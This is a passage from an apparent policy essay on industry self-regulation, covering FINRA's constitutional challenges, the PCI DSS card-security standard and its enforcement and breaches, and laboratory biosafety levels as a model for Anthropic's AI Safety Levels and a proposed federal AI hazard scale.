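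The SEC accepted some responsibility for failing to prevent the conduct. Its staff had described similar practices in 1963, and one witness with 35 years in the business testified that the convention was older than that. The 1975 amendments had given the SEC ample power to act, but it opened its inquiry only after the economists' study, many lawsuits and press reports had made the problem public.

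### Private bodies with public power

The *Schechter* problem was never fully resolved. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give governmental power to an unsupervised private body, but courts allow private bodies to help with regulation if they remain subordinate to public officials. The doctrine caused FINRA's predecessor little difficulty for decades. Potter's *FINRA* cites *Todd & Co. v. SEC*, a 1977 appeals court ruling, as one that upheld the system.

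Alpine Securities, a brokerage that FINRA wanted to expel through an expedited procedure, reopened the question by arguing that FINRA was unconstitutional whether it was private or part of the government. Alpine argued that if FINRA is private, it exercises government power without enough oversight, and if it is part of the government, its officials should have been appointed as the Constitution requires.

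In 2024 the D.C. Circuit ruled narrowly for Alpine, finding at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Expulsion differs from other penalties because the firm must close its securities business, and winning later at the SEC can't undo the damage, as the Yale Journal on Regulation explains. The court did not rule on the appointments argument. FINRA could still investigate Alpine and hold a hearing, but it could no longer expel the firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

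A dispute over horse racing has tested how much government supervision a private regulator needs. In 2020 Congress created the private Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority to write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety, under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) traces the litigation. The Fifth Circuit held in November 2022 that the authority's rulemaking was not sufficiently subordinate to the FTC. Congress responded by letting the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the authority's rules, a power modelled on the SEC's. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended rulemaking system have accepted it.

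The lower courts disagree about enforcement. The racing authority can issue subpoenas, conduct searches and impose fines, and the FTC can review a penalty only after the authority has imposed it. In 2025 the Supreme Court told the lower courts to reconsider in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. In that case it had upheld a telephone subsidy programme run with a private administrator because the government agency remained in control. The Sixth Circuit upheld the racing law again in December 2025, reasoning that the FTC has "the final say" over enforcement as well as rulemaking, according to the State Bar of Michigan.

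The Fifth Circuit (2026) concluded that the *Consumers' Research* ruling did not affect its earlier decision, and in June it struck down the enforcement provisions. It considered after-the-fact review too weak a check on subpoenas and searches. The racing authority had compared itself to FINRA, but the court noted that the SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself, cancel FINRA's registration and remove its directors. The FTC has none of those powers over the racing authority. By July, the states that lost in the Sixth Circuit had asked the Supreme Court to hear their case, and the authority planned to appeal the Fifth Circuit's ruling, which that court had put on hold.

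The growth of federal control over securities self-regulation therefore helps protect FINRA in court. A body closer to Douglas's original plan, with the SEC rarely intervening, would be easier to challenge.

SEC supervision may not satisfy every objection to FINRA. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA's officials exercise executive power and that the Constitution therefore requires the government to appoint them. Morgan's organisation, the Washington Legal Foundation, has made the same argument in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. More SEC review would not resolve this objection, because it concerns how officials are appointed. The Sixth Circuit, in ruling against Smith, also asked whether defendants in cases like his have a right to a jury. FINRA and the SEC both decide cases before their own adjudicators, so a broad ruling in favour of that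 right would make enforcement slower and more expensive for both.

### The cost of closer supervision

Even in the report that condemned NASD, the SEC repeated the usual arguments for self-regulation. People in the industry understand the business and should be able to respond quickly to problems. They supplement the government's resources, and they can enforce ethical standards higher than the law requires.

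The Cato Institute's commentary argues that the constitutional remedy, closer supervision, undermines the argument that self-regulation is faster. A private regulator with little supervision may use public power without answering to the public, but closer supervision brings the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. Alpine's case shows this conflict. Quickly expelling a brokerage protects any customers it is harming, but if FINRA is wrong, the expulsion destroys a lawful business before any public official has looked at the case.

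Thomas, who wants a similar body for frontier AI, replies that government agencies are no better placed. Congress could in theory give an agency industry funding, competitive salaries and faster procedures, but he argues that it has repeatedly given this combination to self-regulators and never to a direct regulator. *Governing AI Without Agencies* adds that agencies face growing procedural limits and more legal challenges to their rules. A supervised private body might therefore be faster than an agency, even if it is slower than its founders hoped.

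That reply is reasonable about hiring and funding but less convincing about rulemaking, because a rule that needs approval from both the private body and the agency can take longer. The delay also depends on the type of decision. FINRA's examiners can inspect a firm without asking the SEC first, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling affected expulsion rather than routine inspections. The Cato commentary itself suggests reserving the fullest procedures for the most serious penalties and setting fixed deadlines for the agency's review.

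Thomas also values a self-regulator's independence from the president. The president can now remove the heads of regulatory agencies at will, but not the board of a private body, so the board could keep its policies steadier when administrations change. Morgan objects to this independence because it leaves executive power with people the president did not appoint. The feature Thomas values as policy may therefore make a self-regulator harder to defend in court.

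The argument about speed also assumes that self-regulators want to act, and the Nasdaq scandal suggests that they may not. NASD's committee knew about the pricing convention four years before the public did, and it could have opened an investigation without the SEC's approval. Its members had the expertise, but they also profited from the spreads.

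## The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a set of rules for protecting credit and debit card data. It applies to any business that stores, processes or transmits card numbers, from a pizza shop to an airline. The major card companies own the council that writes the standard, and no public authority supervises that council the way the SEC supervises FINRA.

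### From separate programmes to one council

When thieves use a stolen card number, US law protects the cardholder, so the bank that issued the card has usually borne the loss. A shop or payment processor whose poor security let the thieves in paid little, so it had little reason to spend more on security. In *Government and Private Sector Roles in Providing Information Security*, MacCarthy sees PCI DSS as a remedy for this problem. MacCarthy is a former Visa executive, but the economic argument is standard. This remedy is an unusual kind of self-regulation because the card networks wrote the rules mainly for shops and processors, whereas nuclear operators and securities dealers wrote rules for themselves.

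Visa announced a security programme in 1999 and put it into force in 2001, according to Worldpay, a payment processor. Mastercard, American Express and Discover followed with their own programmes. A business that accepted all four brands had to follow four sets of rules, which TaoSecurity's *Payment Card Industry Security Guidelines* (2005) lists. According to Visa's *Security Standards*, Visa and Mastercard agreed on common requirements in 2004. These became PCI DSS.

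On 7 September 2006 Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and the Japanese company JCB founded the PCI Security Standards Council. They announced it in the council's *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security* (2006) and published version 1.1 of the standard the same day. The council maintains the standard and approves the companies that check compliance. It can't fine anyone, because each card brand kept its own enforcement programme.

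### The twelve requirements

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), currently at version 4.0.1, groups twelve requirements under six aims.

| Aim | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Secure the network | 1. Maintain network security controls<br>2. Configure all systems securely |
| Protect account data | 3. Protect stored data<br>4. Encrypt card data sent over public networks |
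| Manage vulnerabilities | 5. Guard against malicious software<br>6. Develop and maintain secure software |
| Control access | 7. Limit access to people who need it<br>8. Identify and authenticate users<br>9. Restrict physical access |
| Monitor and test | 10. Log and monitor all access<br>11. Test security regularly |
| Maintain a policy | 12. Support security with policies and programmes |

Each requirement contains many detailed rules. Requirement 3, for example, divides card data into what a shop may keep and what it must delete. When a customer buys a lamp online, the shop may keep the card number if it has a reason to, but must make it unreadable, for instance by encrypting it. It may keep the customer's name and the expiry date in readable form. Once the bank has approved the payment, the shop must delete the three-digit security code, even if the code is encrypted. The same rule applies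 to PINs and the full contents of the card's magnetic stripe.

Thieves can use the contents of a card's magnetic stripe to make a working counterfeit, and a shop has no legitimate use for them after the sale. The rule against keeping such data is much easier to check than Responsible Care's call for "ongoing reduction" of waste, because an assessor can search a database to see whether it contains security codes.

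### Enforcement through contracts

Michaels Stores, a US chain of craft shops, is an example of how enforcement works. It had more than 1,000 stores and annual sales of nearly $4 billion in March 2009, when its chief information officer, Michael Jones, described the system to a House subcommittee. His testimony appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?* (2010).

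When a Michaels customer pays with a Visa card, the store sends the card data to its acquirer, the bank or processor that handles its card payments. The acquirer passes the data through Visa's network to the issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card, which approves or declines the payment. Visa's rules bind the acquirer, which must make sure that its merchants comply and report on their compliance every year. The acquirer writes these duties into its contract with Michaels. Constantine Cannon (2017), a law firm that has represented merchants against the card networks, objects that the networks punish merchants under rules that "no merchant ever signs directly".

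Merchants that handle more card transactions face stricter checks. Visa's top tier, Level 1, is for merchants with more than six million Visa transactions a year, which almost certainly includes a chain as big as Michaels. Level 2 starts at one million transactions, Level 3 covers online shops with between 20,000 and one million, and Level 4 covers everyone else. A Level 1 merchant normally hires an outside firm (a Qualified Security Assessor) to examine its systems every year, while most smaller merchants assess themselves with a questionnaire. Many merchants must also have an approved vendor scan their internet-facing systems for known weaknesses every three months.

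Michaels had to satisfy more than 220 detailed rules, and Jones complained that assessors interpreted them differently. For example, one rule required staff to acknowledge the company's security policy every year, but it was unclear whether this applied to all of Michaels's employees, about 40,000 people, or only to those who handled card payments.

If a merchant does not comply, the card brand fines the acquirer, which normally passes the fine on. In December 2006 Visa told acquirers that it would charge them $5,000 to $25,000 a month for each large merchant that missed its deadline, and offered $20 million in rewards for those that met it. The highest of these fines comes to $300,000 a year, which alone would not have justified the tens of millions that Jones said retailers like Michaels had spent on compliance. Losing card payments was a more serious threat, because Jones thought a retailer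 like Michaels could not survive without taking Visa. This makes the card networks gatekeepers, a role that some people suggest cloud providers could play for AI developers.

A breach adds further costs. The merchant must pay an approved investigator to find out how the thieves got in. Issuers replace cards and refund customers, and since 2006 they have been able to recover part of that money through a Visa programme. In 2007 the retailer TJX agreed to pay Visa's US issuers up to $40.9 million after a large breach.

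Jones told the subcommittee that Michaels had never found evidence of a breach. In 2014 the company reported that malicious software in its stores had exposed about 2.6 million cards.

### How many firms comply

Visa's enforcement greatly increased formal compliance. In December 2006, 36 per cent of the largest US merchants had validated their compliance. That share rose to 65 per cent in a later count and to about 90 per cent by March 2009. Among midsize merchants, it rose from 15 to 43 per cent between the first two counts.

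These figures show how many merchants passed an annual check. The payment security reports from Verizon, a telecommunications company that sells PCI DSS assessments, instead give the share of organisations that met every requirement at an interim check, before they had fixed the problems Verizon's assessors found. That share was 11 per cent in 2013, rose to 55 per cent in 2016, fell to 28 per cent in 2019 and recovered to 43 per cent in 2020. Verizon's clients are not a random sample, and the mix changes from year to year. Verizon also profits when companies think they need more help. Still, the reports suggest that many firms fix their systems for the assessment and then let them fall out of compliance.

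It is much harder to find out whether compliance prevents breaches. The closest thing to a direct comparison is a 2011 survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, for the security company Imperva. It found that 64 per cent of compliant organisations reported no breach of card data in the previous two years, compared with 38 per cent of the others. The companies reported their own compliance and breaches, and Imperva sold products that help firms comply. Careful companies may also have fewer breaches for reasons unrelated to the standard. No independent study has corrected for this as economists did for Responsible Care, partly because the assessment reports are private.

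### Breaches at certified companies

Heartland Payment Systems was one of the largest US payment processors, serving more than 250,000 merchants. Cheney (2010), in *Heartland Payment Systems*, describes how thieves breached the company, based on a talk by its chief executive, Robert Carr. A web form written eight years earlier had a flaw that let outsiders run database commands on Heartland's server. In late 2007, thieves used the flaw to enter the company's office network. They then spent almost six months working their way into the separate payment network, where they installed software that copied card data as it passed through.

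The attackers who breached Heartland took up to 130 million card numbers, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Heartland Security Breach*. *The Cost Of A Breach, Heartland Style* (Dissent, 2010) notes that the company reported $129 million in breach costs for 2009 and had another $100 million in reserve. Assessors had certified Heartland several times while the flaw was present. After the breach, a specialist investigator who knew there was something to find still needed six weeks to locate the cause.

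The supermarket chain Hannaford was certified as compliant on 28 February 2008, a day after it learned that criminals were selling card numbers stolen from its network. Target passed its assessment in September 2013. Two months later, thieves who had stolen a refrigeration contractor's login put malicious software on Target's cash registers and took about 40 million card numbers. Target then hired Verizon consultants to test its defences. According to a report that the journalist Brian Krebs obtained, the consultants could reach the registers from a deli scale in a different store.

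The card industry answers that these companies had passed an assessment but were no longer compliant when they were breached. Bob Russo, the council's general manager, told the House subcommittee in 2009 that an assessment is a snapshot, while real compliance is a "full-length feature film". A company might pass on Monday and forget to install a software update on Tuesday. Russo said the card brands had never found a breached company in full compliance at the time of its breach. Visa said the same, and removed Heartland from its public list of compliant processors.

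This answer is partly right, since computer systems change every day and assessors usually check only a sample of them. But it is hard to disprove. With more than 200 rules, an investigator who examines a breached company closely will probably find one it had broken. Verizon's figures suggest that an ordinary company would often fail on an ordinary day too. To show that gaps in compliance caused the breaches, the card brands would have to examine similar companies that were not breached just as closely, and they have published no such comparison.

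The standard also required encryption only on public networks, so a company could send card data unencrypted over its own private one. Jones told the subcommittee that Michaels had spent three years asking to send encrypted data to its bank, which could not accept it. The thieves at Hannaford and Heartland stole data as it was being transmitted, so deleting stored security codes would not have stopped them. Carr called compliance a minimum and began to promote encrypting card data along its whole route. Bennie Thompson, who chaired the full committee, thought the standard let companies "check boxes" without being secure.

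### Who pays for fraud

The National Retail Federation, the main US trade association for shops, told the subcommittee that the standard was "a tool to shift risk off the banks". Its witness, David Hogan, pointed out that many shops did not want to store card numbers but kept them because of chargebacks. When a customer disputed a payment, the bank asked the shop for proof of the sale, which the shop looked up by card number. If the shop could not find the record, it lost the money. In 2007 the federation asked the council to end the need for shops to store card data, and Jones suggested that banks could issue a unique code for each approved payment. Hogan said the card industry had dismissed the federation's proposal without addressing its merits.

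MacCarthy sees the shift in costs as an improvement because it gives merchants a reason to be careful, which they used to lack. Brown and Epstein (2008), in *Cybersecurity in the Payment Card Industry*, argue that an outside public body is unlikely to devise a better strategy than the private parties. They add that merchants don't have to accept Visa and Mastercard to stay in business.

That last point is true of some small cafes but not of a chain like Michaels. Levitin (2011) argues in *Private Disordering* that bargaining can't produce efficient rules when one side has so much more power. Losses then often fall on the party least able to refuse them, even if it can do little to prevent fraud.

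Whether the shift is fair depends on the kind of fraud. A shop can easily delete security codes, so it makes sense for a shop that keeps them to pay for the consequences, but no shop can redesign the card. British banks introduced chip-and-PIN cards, and losses on domestic transactions fell by 67 per cent between 2004 and 2007, according to figures quoted by the subcommittee's chairwoman, Yvette Clarke. Some of the fraud moved to countries that still relied on the magnetic stripe. At the time, American banks and card brands were still issuing stripe cards and asking shops to protect the data on them. When the main US networks moved to chips, they again relied on liability. From October 2015, a shop without a chip reader could be charged for counterfeit fraud that a reader would have prevented.

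### Why PCI DSS is not a consensus standard

The council has told Congress that it is one of hundreds of private bodies that write "voluntary consensus standards". Jones disagreed and said the card companies and banks held all the power. The council's own rules largely support his view.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Standards Development Policy* (2026) gives final authority to an Executive Committee made up of the founding card brands and other companies that joined as strategic members. Working groups of representatives from those companies also do most of the drafting. Merchants, banks and technology firms can pay to become participants, comment on drafts and seek a seat on a Board of Advisors. The advisers vote on new standards and major revisions, but only after the Executive Committee has approved the text.

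A draft passes the first ballot if more than half of the advisers who vote are in favour. If it fails, the committee can revise it and call another ballot, in which the draft passes unless at least 67 per cent of all eligible advisers reject it. With 30 eligible advisers, for instance, the draft would pass even if 20 voted against it. If 21 did, the Executive Committee could still publish it by a unanimous vote, as long as it gave the advisers its reasons. A vote against a draft counts as an abstention unless the adviser proposes specific changes.

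Under ISO's rules, by contrast, a draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it, and no group of companies can overrule the result. PCI DSS would also probably not meet the White House circular's condition that no single interest dominates. It is a consortium standard, meaning a group of companies wrote it for its own purposes and decides who may influence it. The contracts made it binding on merchants without their agreement.

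### The partial move into law

The Federal Trade Commission, which protects US consumers, has used the standard without formally adopting it. In 2005 it accused the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club of unfair practices, partly for keeping card data for up to 30 days without a business need. MacCarthy shows that this and other complaints closely matched the standard's rules. Lawyers began warning clients that ignoring PCI DSS could lead to a federal case. MacCarthy believes this contributed to the rise in compliance between 2006 and 2010, though Visa's fines and rewards came at the same time.

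Three states went further and wrote parts of the standard into statute.

| State | What the law took from PCI DSS | Protection for compliant firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota (2007) | The ban on storing security codes, PIN data and full stripe data | None for following the rest of the standard |
| Nevada (2009) | The whole current standard, for businesses that accept cards | No damages for a breach, unless gross negligence or intentional misconduct caused it |
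| Washington (2010) | A certificate of compliance, as a defence | No duty to repay issuers if an assessor had certified the firm within the past year |

Minnesota's law bans storage after a payment is approved, or after 48 hours for debit payments with a PIN. If a company breaks this rule and then suffers a breach, it must repay card issuers' reasonable costs, according to Lathrop GPM's *Commercial Financial Services Brief*. The storage ban began in August 2007 and the duty to repay a year later, according to InfoLawGroup's *Minnesota's "Plastic Card Security Act"* (2007). Banks sued Minneapolis-based Target partly under this law. A federal judge let the claim proceed in 2014, and Target settled with the banks in 2015 for about $39 million.

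MacCarthy criticises the law for fixing one security measure in place while technology changes, and for sending complicated disputes about blame to the courts. California's governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, had vetoed a similar bill in 2007 for the first reason. That worry has not come true so far, since version 4.0.1 of the standard still contains the rule that Minnesota copied. MacCarthy also warned that companies might concentrate on the one rule that could get them sued. This danger is more realistic, because thieves had already begun to steal data in transit.

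Nevada avoided the problem by requiring the current version of the standard, so the council can change what Nevada law requires without another vote by the legislature. This gives a private body controlled by card companies influence over public law similar to what courts have questioned in the securities and horse-racing cases.

Washington's law applies to payment processors, their vendors and businesses that handle more than six million card transactions a year. They must repay issuers for replacing cards if a lack of reasonable care led to a breach. The law's safe harbour treats an assessment from the past year as final, and nobody can revoke it after a breach to make the company liable under this law. A company in Heartland's position would keep its protection even if Visa later decided it had not been compliant. This is fairer to a firm that relied on its assessor, but it rewards firms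 for passing the assessment and gives them less reason to stay secure afterwards.

Morse and Raval (2012) argue in *Private ordering in light of the law* that when states write PCI DSS into statute, they help the card networks move the cost of fraud from issuers to merchants. This argument fits Minnesota best. Nevada and Washington also gave merchants that followed the standard something in return, protection in court that the card networks' own contracts did not offer.

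### Version 4.0.1

Version 4.0 appeared in March 2022, almost four years after the previous version, and added 64 requirements. Thirteen applied immediately, and the other 51 were recommendations until they became mandatory on 31 March 2025, according to Bloomfield's slides, *Latest Insights from the PCI Security Standards Council* (2025). Version 4.0.1, from June 2024, corrected errors and added no requirements.

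Two of the delayed rules deal with a newer way of stealing card data. An online shop's payment page often runs small programs, called scripts, from other companies. If thieves alter one, it can copy customers' card details as they type them, even if the shop stores no card data. Thieves did this to British Airways in 2018, although the airline had once had a seat on the council's Board of Advisors. The new rules require merchants to approve every script on the payment page and to detect tampering. They became compulsory nearly seven years after that attack, and the PCI Security Standards Council's *Coffee with the Council Podcast* acknowledged that even then firms said they needed more guidance. The council responded with further guidance and a revised questionnaire for small online merchants.

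The council has now started work on the next version. It invited comments on version 4.0.1 between 3 June and 20 July 2026. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026) required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement and limited each company to 50 comments. The council also asked whether particular requirements needed to change because of AI and mobile technology.

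## Biosafety levels in laboratories

Biosafety levels are four sets of precautions for laboratory work with microbes, numbered from 1 for harmless bacteria to 4 for viruses such as Ebola. Scientists and public agencies wrote them, and companies played only a small part, so concern for commercial reputation, which united chemical firms and nuclear operators, explains less here. Researchers worried more about infecting themselves or their neighbours, and about losing public money and the freedom to run experiments. The AI developer Anthropic modelled its safety levels loosely on this system in 2023, and a US proposal from November 2026 would have federal agencies write a similar scale for the whole AI industry.

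### From Camp Detrick to Asilomar

Much of the early work on containment took place at Camp Detrick in Maryland, where the US Army ran its biological weapons laboratories from 1943. Safety staff there studied how ordinary tasks, such as opening a tube or emptying a pipette, released microbes into the air. They also developed sealed cabinets with built-in gloves. In 1974 the federal Centers for Disease Control (CDC) published a classification that matched rising levels of containment to groups of microbes with similar hazards.

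Those microbes caused known diseases, but gene splicing could produce organisms that nobody had observed. The biochemist Paul Berg had planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after other scientists objected. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and on joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria.

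About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the moratorium. Lawyers warned them that they and their universities could be sued if someone fell ill. The participants agreed that most experiments could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk, and that a few should still wait. They also endorsed using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory as a second line of defence. The organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda, so the resulting rules dealt with accidents and offered little protection against deliberate misuse.

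The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these conclusions into its Guidelines of June 1976, which set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment. The middle biological level required that no more than one bacterium in 100 million be able to preserve the spliced DNA under specified conditions outside the laboratory. For some experiments, researchers could choose between stricter physical containment and stricter biological containment.

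NIH started with strict rules and relaxed them as evidence came in. In one test, its scientists put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice in a maximum-containment laboratory. The altered bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus. By the early 1980s, the agency had exempted most routine gene splicing from its special controls.

### What the four levels require

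In 1984 the CDC and NIH published *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, a manual that covered infectious microbes in general and that they presented as a voluntary code of practice. The sixth edition, from 2020, keeps the four biosafety levels, each of which adds precautions to the one below.

| Level | Typical microbes | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strains not known to cause disease in healthy adults | Open benches, handwashing, no food or drink |
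| 2 | *Salmonella*, hepatitis B virus | Trained staff, restricted entry, a ventilated safety cabinet for work that creates splashes or airborne droplets |
| 3 | Tuberculosis bacteria and others that can spread through the air and kill | Two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inwards, all open work inside a cabinet |
| 4 | Ebola and Marburg viruses | An isolated zone, filtered exhaust air, treated waste water, and either sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply |

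The biosafety level depends on both the microbe and the work being done with it. Biologists put each microbe in a risk group according to how it spreads, how ill it makes people and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. The risk group is the starting point for a risk assessment, which also considers the procedure, the quantity, the equipment and the skill of the staff. A hospital technician who tests a patient's sputum for tuberculosis can often work at level 2 if the method creates no airborne droplets. Growing tuberculosis bacteria in quantity calls for level 3, because a dropped flask could release enough of them to infect everyone in the room.

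Before work starts, the scientist reviews the plan with a biosafety specialist and, at many institutions, a committee. The laboratory has to revisit the assessment whenever the microbe, the method or the staff change.

### How advice gained force

Funding was the first means of enforcing the NIH Guidelines. Once an institution receives any NIH support for research with recombinant or synthetic DNA, the Guidelines cover all such research there, including projects that a company or charity pays for. NIH can suspend or end the funding if the institution breaks the Guidelines. Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal research grants after trying gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approvals.

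An institutional biosafety committee does the day-to-day checking. It must have at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. The outside members represent local people, but the institution still appoints the committee that reviews its own scientists. Since June 2025, NIH has required these committees to post their meeting minutes, so outsiders can at least see what they approved.

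Local governments went further than NIH could. When Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped such work for several months and asked a panel of residents to study it. The panel, which included a nurse and a former mayor but no gene-splicing researcher, heard both sides and recommended allowing the research under the NIH Guidelines with some additions. In February 1977, the city adopted these rules in an ordinance that covered every laboratory in Cambridge, regardless of who funded it. Many biotechnology companies later settled there. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on gene splicing in the same period but passed none, partly because scientists lobbied against them.

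Fear of terrorism led to federal biosafety law. In 1995 a man with ties to white supremacists ordered plague bacteria by post from a commercial supplier. Congress responded the next year by regulating transfers of the most dangerous microbes and toxins, known as select agents. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, it required anyone who possessed select agents to register. These laboratories must now have their staff screened by the FBI, accept federal inspections and follow a written biosafety plan suited to the risk. Under the regulations, laboratories should consider the CDC and NIH manual when they write the plan, which gives the voluntary manual a role in binding law without making all of it compulsory.

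Breaking these rules carries penalties. In 2006, a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, while cleaning a test chamber, and the university failed to report it. A campaign group found out through public records requests. The CDC suspended the university's select agent work in 2007, and the university paid a $1 million fine in 2008.

In 2008, a workshop under the European standards body CEN produced an agreement on managing biological risks in laboratories. In 2019, ISO published ISO 35001, which, like ISO 14001, is a management system standard. It requires a laboratory to identify its biological risks, assign responsibility, train people, investigate incidents and correct what went wrong. It doesn't define the four biosafety levels, so a certificate shows that a laboratory manages its risks systematically but doesn't show that it has the containment a given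 level requires, such as inward airflow.

### Laboratories outside the rules

A privately funded US laboratory still has no general duty to follow the NIH Guidelines or the manual if its institution takes no relevant federal money, it handles no select agents, and no state or local law applies. Workplace safety law does cover its employees and includes specific rules for blood-borne diseases, and NIH invites companies to follow the Guidelines. Canada closed this gap with a statute that has required a licence for most work with human pathogens since 2015, regardless of funding.

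The authorities may know little about such a laboratory, as a case in Reedley, California, shows. In December 2022 a city code-enforcement officer noticed a garden hose coming out of a supposedly empty warehouse. The building contained an unlicensed laboratory belonging to a company that sold medical tests. The laboratory held about a thousand mice, as well as containers labeled with the names of dangerous infections.

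GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* predicts that more laboratories will operate at the edges of the biosafety system. AI is making advanced biology easier, which could bring in hobbyists, poorly funded laboratories and newcomers without biosafety staff, most of whom would mean no harm.

President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, dealt mainly with federally funded work. It paused "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning certain experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread, until the White House replaced the existing policy. Institutions that broke the new rules could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The White House missed its early September 2025 deadline for the replacement policy. NIH also began a broader review of its biosafety rules that year. For research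 without federal funding, the order directed officials to produce a strategy and propose legislation to fill any gaps in their authority. It also required them to revise the federal rules on screening DNA orders, which can affect private laboratories through their suppliers. An executive order can change the terms of a grant quickly, but extending the rules to laboratories that take no grants generally requires a law.

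### Infections without a denominator

GovAI describes laboratory accidents as frequent but usually less serious than deliberate misuse. Counts of laboratory infections support the claim that accidents are frequent, but they are much weaker evidence of whether biosafety levels have reduced the danger. The microbiologist Robert Pike, who spent decades collecting cases from surveys and journals, had counted 4,079 infections and 168 deaths worldwide by 1979. Fewer than one in five of the infections in Pike's records followed a known accident. Karen Brandt Byers and Lynn Harding later found 1,267 infections with symptoms and 22 deaths in the literature from roughly the next two decades.

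That looks like progress, but nobody knows how many people were at risk in either period. The number of infections that appear in such a count is

*k* = *p* × *r* × *N* × *T*

where *N* is the number of laboratory workers, *T* is the number of years, *r* is the true infection rate per worker per year and *p* is the share of infections that someone reports. Researchers know *k* and *T*. If the count halves, the work may have become twice as safe, or half as many cases may have reached a journal. Pike's surveys also asked laboratories directly, while the later count relied on published reports, which probably lowered *p*.

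The US government could not supply *N* for the more dangerous laboratories either. In 2009 GAO found that no federal agency knew how many level 3 laboratories the country had. Fort Detrick, formerly Camp Detrick, was a rare exception because the Army recorded hours worked. Its weapons programme had 456 infections and three deaths between 1943 and 1969. The infection rate was below ten per million hours worked, or fewer than two infections a year per 100 full-time workers. Even this rate is hard to apply to other laboratories because Detrick's staff were vaccinated.

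Reporting is better for select agents, because the law requires it. Between 2004 and 2010, US laboratories reported more than 600 possible releases, which led to 11 known infections and no deaths. These figures cover only registered laboratories and may miss mild infections that workers never connected with their jobs.

Individual accidents are more informative about causes. In 2004 two researchers at a Beijing institute caught SARS after colleagues removed virus from a high-containment laboratory, wrongly believing it was dead. The infection spread to others, and one researcher's mother died. CDC staff made a similar mistake with anthrax in 2014 and potentially exposed dozens of colleagues. In both cases people carried the pathogen out of containment rooms that were working, because they trusted a procedure for killing it that they had not checked properly.

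Work at lower biosafety levels also causes harm. A strain of *Salmonella* linked to teaching and clinical laboratories made 109 people ill in 38 US states in 2010 and 2011, and one of them died. Some of the patients were young children who had never been in a laboratory but lived with someone who worked or studied in one.

### Why the WHO moved away from fixed levels

The World Health Organization (WHO) had used four levels in its own laboratory manual since 1983. Officials in many countries assumed that a microbe's risk group number determined the laboratory level, so that all work with a risk group 3 microbe, for example, needed a level 3 laboratory, although the manual had never said so.

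As a result, poor countries spent scarce money on elaborate ventilation systems they could not maintain, or went without tests that a simpler laboratory could have performed safely. An expensive building could also make staff overconfident, even though most accidents come from human error and poor technique.

The fourth edition of the WHO's Laboratory Biosafety Manual, published in December 2020, bases safety measures on the work being done. A laboratory estimates how likely an accident is and how bad the consequences would be, chooses controls, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. All laboratories follow a set of core requirements, which the WHO expects to be enough for most tests. Riskier work calls for "heightened control measures" suited to the particular danger, and a small amount of work needs maximum containment.

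The change requires more of assessors. It is easier for an inspector to check that a room has two sets of doors than to check that a manager's judgement was sound, and a laboratory under pressure may find reasons to call its own work safe. Fixed levels also let a funder or foreign partner know roughly what to expect. The United States has kept fixed levels, although its manual also requires a risk assessment.

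### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and said it had loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASL) on biosafety levels. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities that were not yet of much practical use. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic left the higher levels to be defined later.

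At first the same ASL number could describe both a model and its safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic separated the two, using capability thresholds for what a model could do and ASL standards for how the company must protect it. Laboratories make the same distinction between a microbe's risk group and the biosafety level of the work. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares policies from twelve developers and lists capability thresholds as a shared feature. Most of those developers did not copy the biosafety numbering.

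Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to its model Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological or similar weapon. Anthropic had not established that the model had this ability, but could no longer rule it out. It added filters against dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and anyone would need to run a copy.

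Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and gave the numbered levels a smaller role. They remain one company's system. No outside committee like those in universities has to approve Anthropic's choice of level, and no funder can withdraw a grant if it chooses wrongly.

### The proposal for a federal hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would take the choice of levels away from companies. The document, which The Washington Sun hosts online, names no author. Mills (2026) reports in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* that Senator Mark Kelly called for "safeguards and independent examiners" in AI companies that same month and compared AI with nuclear weapons. Kelly's remarks closely resemble the proposal, but that does not establish that Kelly or Kelly's staff wrote it.

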